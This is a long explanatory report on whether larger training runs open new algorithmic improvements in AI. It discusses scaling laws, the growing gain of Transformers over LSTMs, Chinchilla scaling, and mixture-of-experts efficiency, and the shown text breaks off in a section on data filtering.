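# Does more compute keep opening new algorithmic improvements in AI?

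## What does it mean for more compute to open new algorithmic improvements?

AI systems get better for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more computing power, and researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. Some researchers now suspect that the two are linked, and that growth in computing power keeps leading to better methods, though forecasters often treat them as separate inputs. If they are linked, research could keep producing better methods while computing power grows, and could slow considerably if that growth stops.

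### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer has it predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in one training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). An academic experiment might use 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the largest runs of 2026 use something like 10²⁶, a billion times more. The compute frontier is the size of the largest runs at a given date.

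Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next fragment a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually comes next, averaged over a large sample. A model that always gave the right fragment one chance in eight would have a loss of about 2.1, and one that always gave it one chance in four would have a loss of about 1.4. No model reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the lowest achievable loss at 1.9 in its experiments.

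A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, for how loss falls as the runs get bigger. In its simplest form it reads

loss = E + k × C⁻ᵃ

where C is training compute, E is the floor, and k and a come from the fit. The exponent a is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains.

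An algorithmic improvement is a change that gives better results from the same compute. It may alter the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's weights), the training recipe, or the choice and cleaning of data. "Algorithmic" is a slightly inaccurate word for changes to data. Anson Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, prefers "software progress" because he thinks much of the measured improvement comes from better data.

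### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposed comparing methods by the training compute they save. Benchmark scores are a poor unit for this because five points on one test may take far more skill than five points on another. A method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2x if it reaches the same loss as the old method with half the FLOP. To estimate the gain, a researcher trains a model with the new method and works out how much compute the old method would need to match its performance. The gain is that amount divided by the compute used with the new method.

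That procedure gives one number at one scale. Gundlach and colleagues generalized it to a function, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is flat, the improvement is scale-independent, and a developer can learn its value at every scale from a test at any one size. If f rises or falls with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and the developer has to test at several sizes to find the pattern. Davidson and colleagues start from the compute of the improved model, while Gundlach and colleagues start from that of the old one. The two conventions give the same figure for a scale-independent improvement, but different figures at the same nominal size for a scale-dependent one.

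Scaling laws can explain why a new method's gain rises with compute. Suppose the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.05 under the old method. If the new method has a smaller coefficient k and the same exponent, its gain is the same at every scale. If its exponent is 0.06, the gain grows by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in the new model's compute. A gain of 2x at 10¹⁸ FLOP then becomes 20x at 10²³ FLOP without any further change to the method.

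Ho illustrates the same contrast with a line on a graph, with capability on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal. A scale-independent improvement shifts the line to the left, and a scale-dependent one tilts it. Most estimates of the pace of progress include only the shift. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes only a shift in its main calculation and leaves the size of any tilt for later work.

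Multi-query attention is an example of an idea that became more useful as models grew. It reduces the memory a model needs for attention, the operation that relates each fragment of text to the others. According to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major constraint, so its benefits were not obvious. Memory later became a major constraint in larger models, and the developers of PaLM, Falcon and StarCoder adopted it. By contrast, layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, helped both small and large models.

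### The claim and its two models

James Tillman made the claim in its strong form in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, writing that scaling up compute "keeps opening up new possible unseen algorithmic buckets". Forethought, a research group concerned with very rapid AI progress, published the note on 13 August 2026. Tillman was discussing whether governments could let training runs grow while holding algorithms back. The claim rests on a contrast between two views of how research works.

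In one picture, researchers draw improvements from a fixed pool, and growth in compute doesn't change how many improvements the pool contains or how good they are. More compute may allow more experiments, but making each experiment bigger doesn't make it more likely to find something useful. The search can still speed up because one discovery leads to others, or slow down because each discovery leaves one fewer to make. A method worth 3x today will still be worth 3x if somebody finds it in two years. On this view, algorithmic progress would have been about as fast without the boom in data centres.

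The other picture has many pools of improvements, each belonging to a range of training compute. A pool unlocks when the compute frontier reaches the scale at which its improvements start to make a real difference, and it empties slowly as more researchers get enough compute to explore it. In this picture, the size of an experiment matters, because a new idea usually starts as a rough implementation and has to compete with an old method that people have tuned for years. Suppose the roughness reduces its efficiency by 30%. A true gain of 1.2x then looks like a loss (0.84x), and the researcher drops the idea. At a scale where the true gain is 5x, the same rough version still shows a 3.5x gain. Tillman suggests that compute can in this way substitute for "research taste", the ability to tell which unpromising results deserve another try. Delay also makes a discovery more valuable, because a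 method that gives a 3x gain today might give a 100x gain on the training runs of a later year. This picture also implies that past progress would have been much slower if compute had not grown.

The case for the second picture starts with measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, gains a larger advantage over its predecessor as compute grows. They also traced most of the progress they could account for to scale-dependent changes. This supports the picture's claim about the value of improvements, but there is much less support for its further claim that the space of improvements keeps growing. For that, Tillman offers two arguments, which the note calls philosophical. The first is that the human brain is in large part a scaled-up primate brain but can do calculations no other primate can. The second is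 that organising ten thousand people well probably yields more than organising ten people well. Both analogies make it plausible that large systems have more room for good design, but neither indicates how much more. Tillman also allows that one pool of improvements may differ enormously from the next, so a later pool could be poorer.

The pools may not correspond closely to FLOP either. Some improvements depend more on a capable model than on a large training run. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind current reasoning models, has nothing to reinforce unless the model sometimes gets an answer right. Better algorithms can bring a model to that point without extra compute, so research alone might open some of these pools.

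*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces the contrast to two formulas. The conventional one is capability = A × C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and C is training compute, so improving the algorithms raises capability by the same factor at any scale. The paper's extreme alternative is capability = min(A, C) × C. With C at 10, raising A from 4 to 10 increases capability from 40 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 50 adds nothing until compute grows.

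They also caution against relying too heavily on the historical record, since developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. A laboratory that expects its next model to use ten times the compute has little incentive to look for methods that work well only at today's size, and it could not have validated methods for a size it could not reach. Academic groups, which are short of compute, already work to some extent on making better use of small runs. If everyone faced the same limit, research might shift in that direction, a response that economists call directed technical change. So there may be few known improvements at a fixed size because few remain to be found, or because few people have looked.

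### An earlier version from 2013

The idea that more compute opens new algorithmic improvements is older than large language models. The economist Robin Hanson raised it in a 2013 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, to explain why algorithms and hardware had improved at similar rates. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, a pace almost nothing else useful had matched, and he estimated that the rate for algorithms was within a factor of two of that. The similarity was puzzling because huge, tightly coordinated companies make hardware, while algorithms come from scattered specialists who watch and copy each other.

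His figures came from several fields. Calculations for one production-planning problem became 43 million times faster over 15 years, with faster processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. For sparse linear systems, which are widely used in engineering, hardware contributed four orders of magnitude of improvement over 25 years and software contributed six. In chess programs, the two contributed about equally. Because software was well ahead in the first two cases, the match is loose and holds only when comparing orders of magnitude.

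Hanson considered several explanations, including better programming tools and the possibility that algorithms drive hardware. He found it most plausible that hardware drives algorithms. He suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most are hard to explore on existing machines. Better machines let people test more of these ideas, and some beat the best existing method.

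A few days later he added a second mechanism. People may already know of better algorithms that cannot work on small machines because of their large overhead. Suppose one method takes n² steps on a problem of size n, and another takes 1,000 × n. The second is ten times slower at n = 100, equally fast at n = 1,000, and a thousand times faster at n = 1,000,000. As machines grow, users switch to methods with larger overheads, and an observer who looks only at results will see steady algorithmic progress.

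Testing more ideas is compatible with a fixed pool of ideas, since better hardware only lets people draw from it faster. The overhead mechanism is closer to unlocking, except that Tillman's buckets are "unseen", while Hanson's algorithms were already known but weren't worth using until machines were large enough.

Hanson drew two testable predictions from the idea that hardware gains drive algorithmic gains. By then, chips had nearly stopped getting faster at doing one step after another (serial computing) but were still improving at doing many steps at once (parallel computing). If the idea is right, algorithms for parallel machines should keep improving as before, while those for serial machines should improve more slowly. When limits on power eventually slow parallel hardware too, progress in algorithms should slow by a comparable amount. He did not test either prediction in the post.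 The match in growth rates cannot show whether algorithmic progress depends on hardware, because a growing field with growing budgets would improve both even if neither depended on the other.

### What it could mean for the space to grow

"The space of improvements grows" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. The "pool" at a given training compute is the set of all changes, found or not, that would beat the current best recipe at that compute. For example, a change is in the pool at 10²⁶ FLOP if its compute-equivalent gain over that recipe, measured at that scale, is above one.

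The pool might grow in number if changes whose gain was below one at a smaller scale rise above it, as the algorithm with the large overhead does at n = 1,000. Its total value might grow, even without new members, if the existing ones produce bigger gains. Or its members might become easier to find, so that a researcher is more likely to discover one in a month of work or a single experiment.

The number of useful changes can fall while their total value rises. Suppose there are ten possible changes at 10²⁴ FLOP, each worth 1.1x. At 10²⁶, six of them no longer help, three are still worth 1.1x, and one is worth 5x. Only four useful changes remain, but if gains multiplied, their total value would have risen from 2.6x to 6.7x. In practice gains do not quite multiply. Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements together gave less than the product of their separate gains. The best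 change would also be much easier for a researcher to spot, though a second one might be harder to find.

Measurements of scale-dependent gains are mostly evidence about the value of algorithmic improvements. When an experiment shows that a known method's advantage over an older one grows with the size of the run, existing knowledge has become worth more, but that result alone doesn't show how many improvements remain undiscovered. Once developers have adopted the method, it is part of the current best recipe and no longer in the pool of available improvements. Its advantage over the abandoned method can keep growing for years without giving researchers anything new to find.

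The pool of improvements can also change without growing. If forty changes stop helping between one generation of models and the next and forty others start helping, researchers who had tried most of the old set have a new set to work through. This turnover could do as much as growth to keep researchers from running out of ideas, since either one gives them improvements that nobody has tried. However, it also means that some of what people learned at the smaller scale no longer applies.

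### What it could mean for compute to stay fixed

The natural way to test the claim is to ask what would happen if compute stopped growing, but writers who ask this do not all have the same quantity in mind.

"More compute" could mean a larger training run. The unlocking model depends on the size of the run, and Gundlach and colleagues hold it constant when they compare methods at a given number of FLOP. If the size of each run were capped, a developer could still buy more chips and run far more experiments within the cap. Improvements that require larger runs would stay undiscovered, or at least nobody could benefit from them, but the search for improvements that work in smaller runs would speed up.

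Another is experiment compute, which developers use to test ideas. In the budgets for which figures exist, it is much larger than the compute for final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of research and development compute spending went to the final runs of released models. The share was about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data generation and models that were never released. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of actual operations is probably somewhat higher. With a fixed amount of experiment compute, a developer can run more tests or larger ones: 10²⁵ FLOP is enough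 for ten thousand tests at 10²¹ FLOP or ten at 10²⁴. Under Hanson's first mechanism, the small tests would be the better choice, but under the unlocking model they might miss the methods that matter most.

The third is the total stock of hardware, which people usually mean when they discuss a software intelligence explosion, a self-accelerating advance in which AI improves its own software on existing chips. The other two quantities can still change when the stock is fixed. A company that gives a tenth of its research compute to final runs could make the next one five times larger by giving it half, leaving less for experiments, or it could let the run continue for more months. The company could increase the scale of its runs somewhat in either way, but it could not keep doing so for long.

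Models of such an explosion differ in which of these quantities they include. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, assume that total compute, including experiment compute, stays constant while the supply of AI research labour rises with software quality. Cunningham and colleagues include training compute, experiment compute and the compute for running AI researchers as separate quantities. Ho wrote in February 2026 that existing models made software progress depend on research effort, sometimes along with experiment compute, and that none he knew of explicitly counted larger training runs as a source of progress. In such a model, a pool of improvements that opens only at 10²⁸ FLOP is as easy to reach from 10²⁶ FLOP as any other pool.

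## Do some algorithms gain more as training runs grow?

Most of the algorithmic changes that researchers have tested at several training run sizes save about the same share of compute at each size. The share saved by switching to the Transformer, however, varies greatly with size, and that switch may account for most of the measured gain in training efficiency since 2012. Forecasters who leave the size of training runs out of their models in effect assume that a better algorithm saves the same share at every size.

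### How a steeper curve becomes a growing gain

Suppose the loss above the floor is a × C^(−α) under the old algorithm and b × C^(−β) under the new one. Here C is training compute, a and b are coefficients, and the new exponent β is larger than α. Both algorithms share the same floor, which depends on the text and not on the model. By the definition of the gain f, the new algorithm reaches the old one's loss with C/f of compute:

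a × C^(−α) = b × (C/f)^(−β)

Solving for C/f gives (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β), and dividing C by that gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

Because β is larger than α, the gain in theory keeps growing with compute. The same gain written in terms of the new model's compute, C′, is (a/b)^(1/α) × C′^(β/α − 1), which rises more steeply.

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM, the architecture it replaced, grows with compute. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one fragment at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer lets each fragment draw directly on all the earlier ones. Epoch AI quotes a gain of 6.3x for the Transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. Both compute figures are the Transformer's own, so the steeper form applies. Compute rises 30-fold between the two points and the gain rises 4.1-fold, so the slope is log 4.1 / log 30, or about 0.42. Each tenfold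 increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.6. If the same trend held outside this range, the two architectures would break even at about 10¹³ FLOP, and the gain would reach about 14,000x at 10²³ FLOP.

This calculation illustrates the formula and is not an estimate, because any two points fit a straight line perfectly, and an LSTM would need about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10²³, over ten billion times as much as any of the LSTM runs behind these figures. The result also depends heavily on which model is given 10²³ FLOP. If the LSTM is, the same two loss curves give a slope of about 0.29 and a gain of roughly 800x.

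### Small changes at a small scale

The measurements behind the example come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach and colleagues have revised several times. The paper starts from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That estimate came from a statistical analysis of hundreds of published models. If it was right, it should have been possible to find the algorithmic changes responsible and add up their contributions.

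They looked for them with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a working system with an older version and measure how much worse the system performs. They tested a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant could reach.

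Most of the gains were small. Normalizing the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it gave a 1.87x gain. AdamW, an optimizer that adapts its step size to each parameter, gave 1.67x over plain gradient descent. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing the order of the text, gave 1.44x over the original encoding, and SwiGLU, a newer activation function, gave 1.17x. The choice among three common learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference. They also noticed that papers introducing such changes tended to report larger gains than later comparisons did. All the changes they tested came to less than 10x combined, and they estimated from the literature that untested changes added less than another 10x, so at small scale they could explain a factor of at most 100 out of 22,000.

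Even these figures overstate the combined gain when multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to get something close to the 2017 Transformer. The separate gains predicted a combined effect of 3.55x, but the measured effect was 1.33x. For the move from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. (The 6.3x that Epoch AI quotes for this comparison comes from an earlier version of the paper.) Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably work worse than in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed.

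The size of the shortfall depends partly on the method. The figures of 1.33x and 7.9x come from comparing curves fitted to many runs. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7x for the four components, much nearer to the predicted 3.55x, and 5.9x for the move from LSTM to Transformer. So the shortfall for the move to the Transformer looks real, while the one for the four components might be mostly an artefact of the fit.

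### The scaling runs

The researchers then trained three families of models on the same collection of web text: LSTMs, reverted Transformers and modern Transformers. The Transformers had from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to about 20 million. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. For each family, the researchers subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute.

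| Model family | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Older Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM has the smallest coefficient, which would put it ahead in very small runs, but its loss falls more slowly as compute grows. With these exponents, 1 − α/β is 0.28, so the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. For the modern Transformer compared with the older one, 1 − α/β is 0.04, so the gain grows by about 10% per tenfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as independent of scale. Over seven orders of magnitude it would still double, but the gain over the LSTM would grow roughly 90-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also separately compared AdamW with plain gradient descent and found little difference in the exponents.

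This was unexpected, given most earlier work. Theorists had mostly attributed the exponent to the training data and thought the architecture affected only the coefficient. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues had found the same exponent for LSTMs and a related recurrent design, and for two optimizers. In speech, however, Droppo and Elibol had already reported in 2021 that acoustic models scaled more steeply with Transformers than with LSTMs.

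### A mistake that grew more expensive

The other strongly scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data, which required no new component. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (text fragments), so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers use most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which developers call Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 recommendation to small models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), and a warm-up period of constant length.

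Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the error cost, without training anything. They took Hoffmann's fitted formula as the truth, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They then calculated the loss a developer would get from each compute budget by following Kaplan's advice, and how much compute the best split between parameters and tokens would have needed to reach the same loss. At 10²³ FLOP, a developer following Kaplan's rule would train a model with about 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens. The best split under the formula is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

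The resulting gain is about 2.6x at 10¹⁶ FLOP, falls to almost exactly 1x near 10¹⁹, and then rises to 1.9x at 10²¹, 7x at 10²³ and 18x at 10²⁴, so it does not follow a simple power law. The low point lies in the range where Kaplan's group ran its experiments. Following the wrong rule there would have wasted almost no compute, and comparing losses could hardly have revealed the error. The exact figures depend on the accuracy of Hoffmann's constants, but the general shape follows from the two rules diverging as budgets grow.

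### Adding up to 2023

In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues combine these gains along the growth of training runs and get a total gain of 3,360x by 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the switch to Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, meaning 88% of the exponent when 3,360 is written as 10 to the power 3.53. That is a factor of about 1,270. The remaining 12% is a factor of about 2.7, which matches the product of the 1.33x for later refinements and a 2x allowance for mixture-of-experts models.

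Other versions of the paper give different totals. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives 6,930x by 2023, with close to 90% of the logarithmic gain coming from scale-dependent changes. An earlier version extends the calculation to 2025 and gives 21,400x. That total includes a factor of 846 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule and a factor of nearly 10 from correcting the rule.

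The latest total is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000x. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small untested improvements could explain the difference. The 22,000x figure may also be too high. Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025 that developers with the largest runs also tend to have the best algorithms, which makes the effects of scale and algorithms hard to separate in historical data, and that correcting for this could shrink the estimate by an order of magnitude. The rough agreement between the two totals therefore only weakly supports either.

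The total also depends on the assumed size of training runs. The calculation uses a trend line through notable models, and in 2025 that line reached only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the largest runs. Since the gain grows with compute, using the largest runs instead would give a higher total.

### The choice of reference algorithm

When gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress has no single value, because it depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute. The model's efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays the same because they assume a constant 2x advantage.

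Both measurements are correct. The first reflects how an LSTM would fall further and further behind if anyone still trained one. But a growth rate measured against an old algorithm doesn't show how fast researchers are finding better ones. The developer in the example has found no better algorithm. The 63% comes from growth in compute, so anyone using it to forecast next year's algorithms would actually be forecasting next year's compute.

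By the same reasoning, past progress looks much smaller for small models. A group that had trained at 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout the period would have become perhaps tens of times more efficient, not thousands. Developers who could afford ever larger runs got most of the benefit.

### Where the extrapolation is weak

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the conclusion is about models trained with 10²² FLOP or more. Epoch AI describes this as extrapolating "heroically" across five orders of magnitude. A gap between two algorithms that widens steadily in small runs may stop widening in larger ones.

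Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the two exponents. When they changed the difference by 25% in either direction, keeping the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP equal to the measured loss, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed the difference without adjusting anything else, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million, though that test is less fair because it also spoils the fit to their actual runs. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain. Changing the assumed floor between 1.6 and 2.2 mattered much less. So the ranking of causes is fairly robust, but the total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

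Statistical noise is too small to explain a 25% error in the difference, since the fitted exponents have margins of at most 0.001, but tuning could cause one. The Transformer's exponent agrees with other groups' results. Porian and colleagues, using the same tokenizer on slightly different data, found values from 0.092 to 0.106. There are hardly any published results to check the LSTM's exponent against. The researchers used a plain one-layer LSTM based on a strong recipe from 2017, and found that switching off dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training) cut its loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in one test. A two-layer version did worse at every size. They did not test variants developed after 2018.

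If changing one setting can move the loss that much, other useful changes may remain to be found. People spent years working out how to scale Transformers, and nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM could have a steeper curve and reduce the Transformer's advantage. Tuning has narrowed a similar gap before. Researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study showed that most of the gap disappears with small batches and high momentum. However, the LSTM runs used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably helped the LSTM because it had little to remember.

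The other large gap is that they tested neither data nor post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. They ran no experiments on data because loss is not comparable across datasets. In a large comparison by Li and colleagues, most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while a gain of 10x was claimed for the best one. The effects of data might also depend on scale. Sorscher and colleagues found in 2022 that loss can fall faster than any power law if uninformative examples are discarded in the right way. So the 88% is a share of the changes they examined, not of all progress in AI. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by old algorithms gaining value with scale.

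### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

The sharpest disagreement about the results concerns mixture-of-experts models, which Gundlach and colleagues never trained. In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, with many separate networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Compute depends only on the active parameters, those that a token passes through, so a developer can add capacity with almost no extra FLOP.

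One estimate, based on a handful of earlier comparisons, is that the gain in training efficiency is 2x or less at every scale. One of those comparisons was of image models, and another reported 3x but didn't match the budgets carefully. Studies designed to measure scaling found much larger gains.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained over 100 models and estimated that mixture-of-experts models gain 20x over dense ones at 10²⁰ FLOP, rising above 40x beyond 10²⁵. They attribute the growth to how mixture-of-experts models use data. Each expert sees only part of the training text, so the model needs longer training before its extra capacity helps, but it then benefits more from additional text. In their fits, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of text falls with an exponent of 0.147 for mixture-of-experts models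 and 0.127 for dense ones, so the gap widens as larger compute budgets allow longer training.

An influential 2022 study by Clark and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion because it trained all its models on the same 130 billion tokens. It predicted that dense models would outperform mixture-of-experts models above about a trillion parameters. When the amount of text is fixed, larger models are increasingly undertrained, and this hurts mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. Krajewski and colleagues instead increased the amount of text with the compute budget, and the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew too. Whether an architecture seems to gain or lose with scale can therefore depend on what the experimenter holds constant.

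However, their rise from 20x to 40x over five orders of magnitude is only about 15% per tenfold increase in compute, far slower than the growth in the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. They disagree with the 2x estimate mostly about the size of the gain, not its growth. Their figure for 10²⁵ FLOP is also a long extrapolation, since their largest runs were at least a thousand times smaller.

A later study at Ant Group extrapolates less. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and varied the activation ratio, the share of experts that each token uses. Sparser models, which use a smaller share, did better at every budget, and their advantage grew with the budget. The fitted formula has the form

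gain = (1/Â)^p

where Â is an adjusted activation ratio and p rises by 0.076 with every tenfold increase in compute. For a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, 1/Â is about 21, so each tenfold increase multiplies the gain by 21^0.076, or 1.26. With experts of the best size, the formula gives about 4.6x at 10²⁰ FLOP and just over 7x at 10²².

They then checked the second figure by training two models on the same trillion tokens: a sparse model with 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The sparse model ended with a slightly lower loss using about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence that the gain can be well above 2x at realistic sizes. It is weaker evidence that the gain grows with scale, because it tests only one scale and because both models saw the same amount of text instead of the amount that suited each best.

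*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple, 2025) also found that sparser models reached a lower loss at every budget tested, with no noticeable change in the size of the reduction as the budget grew. Taken literally, this result implies a compute-equivalent gain that rises with scale, because a constant reduction in loss takes more and more compute to match as loss nears its floor. Suppose the exponent is 0.1 and sparsity always removes 0.1 from the loss. When a dense model's loss is 1.0 above the floor, it needs 2.9 times the compute to match the sparse model. When its loss is 0.5 above the floor, it needs 9.3 times the compute.

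Theory does not establish whether the gain from adding experts grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) includes cases in which adding experts mainly changes the constants of the scaling law, not the exponents, which would make the gain nearly the same at every scale. The two large empirical studies' estimates of the gain differ by a factor of more than four at 10²⁰ FLOP, but both are far above 2x, and both studies show the gain growing with scale.

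Different dates explain part of the conflict. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain for designs available by 2023, with a fixed number of experts, and they allow that newer designs with many small experts may be scale-dependent. Replacing their 2x with 7x would raise the total from 3,360x to nearly 12,000x, and scale-independent changes would account for only about 3% of it on a logarithmic scale. This substitution would not be fair for 2023, but it suggests that their conclusion would be stronger for a later period.

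### FLOP on paper and FLOP on a cluster

All these gains are calculated as if a FLOP took the same chip time in every architecture. But chips often wait for data, and they wait more with sparse models, because inactive parameters still take up memory and the router has to send tokens back and forth between chips. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, studied this at Amazon with models of up to 79 billion total parameters. When they counted only FLOP, the best model was always the sparsest they had tested, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive for any given token.

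They then replaced the FLOP budget with a hardware budget of four servers of Nvidia B200 chips for five days. Models with more than about 96% of their parameters inactive ran so inefficiently that the servers could not deliver the planned FLOP in that time. The best choice was a less sparse model, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest. A 7x gain in FLOP may therefore be a much smaller gain in money or time. Better memory and faster connections between chips can also make an existing idea more valuable without any increase in training compute.

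Loss can also be misleading. Abnar and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss, the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, possibly because they do less computation per token when answering. The sparser models did no worse on language understanding and general knowledge.

### Old algorithms and undiscovered ones

Growth in compute can make a known algorithm more valuable without giving researchers anything new to find. The scaling formula can show whether that growth also made the algorithm an improvement in the first place. A new algorithm starts to beat the old one at the compute where their curves cross, which is (b/a)^(1/(β−α)). For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the fitted values put the crossing near 10¹³ FLOP, about the same as in the two-point example. Language-model experiments around 2017 were already much larger than that. In training efficiency,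 the Transformer was therefore already an available improvement before anyone found it, and growth in compute did not make it one. Larger runs may have made its advantage easier to see, and they certainly made it worth more.

Chinchilla scaling is a better example of an improvement that became useful only because training runs grew. It corrected a mistaken extrapolation, and the correction gave no gain near 10¹⁹ FLOP but a 7x gain at 10²³. However, developers can correct a given mistake only once, and it is hard to tell from one case whether larger runs will keep exposing new mistakes of that size.

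The best settings for a known design also change as compute grows, so researchers have new settings to find at each scale. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that the best ratio between the compute for experts and the compute for attention follows a power law in the compute per token. Krajewski and colleagues calculated that, relative to an ordinary feed-forward layer, the best experts for a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP are an eighth the size of those for a run of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. But this retuning may not help much. Tian and colleagues found that the best relative size of experts hardly changed with compute, and that models performed about equally well with anywhere from 20% to 50% of compute used for attention.

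The pool of improvements would grow substantially only if many undiscovered algorithms do worse than the current recipe in today's largest training runs but would beat it in larger ones. The experiments so far give little evidence of how many there are, because they cover only ideas that were already discovered and adopted. Of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, two depended strongly on scale and the rest hardly at all. That suggests improvements whose benefit grows steeply with compute are rare, though a single one can outweigh all the others combined. Growth in compute also removes some ideas from the pool, because some algorithms that beat the current recipe in smaller runs fall behind it in larger ones.

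## Which improvements lose their value at larger scale?

Strict data filtering is the best-documented example of a change that helps small training runs but eventually hurts large ones. Some new optimizers and architectures also seem to lose their advantage as models grow, although part of that loss comes from poor tuning. A method that loses its advantage with scale has a smaller exponent in the gain formula than the current recipe, so f(C) falls as C rises and eventually drops below one. As compute grows, the pool's total value therefore rises only if the improvements entering it are worth more than those leaving it.

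### When unfiltered text wins

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers usually discard most of it as spam, repetition or broken text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether this filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of the archive and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, repeating the text many times where that helped. For each dataset, they searched for the combination of model size and training length that gave the lowest loss.

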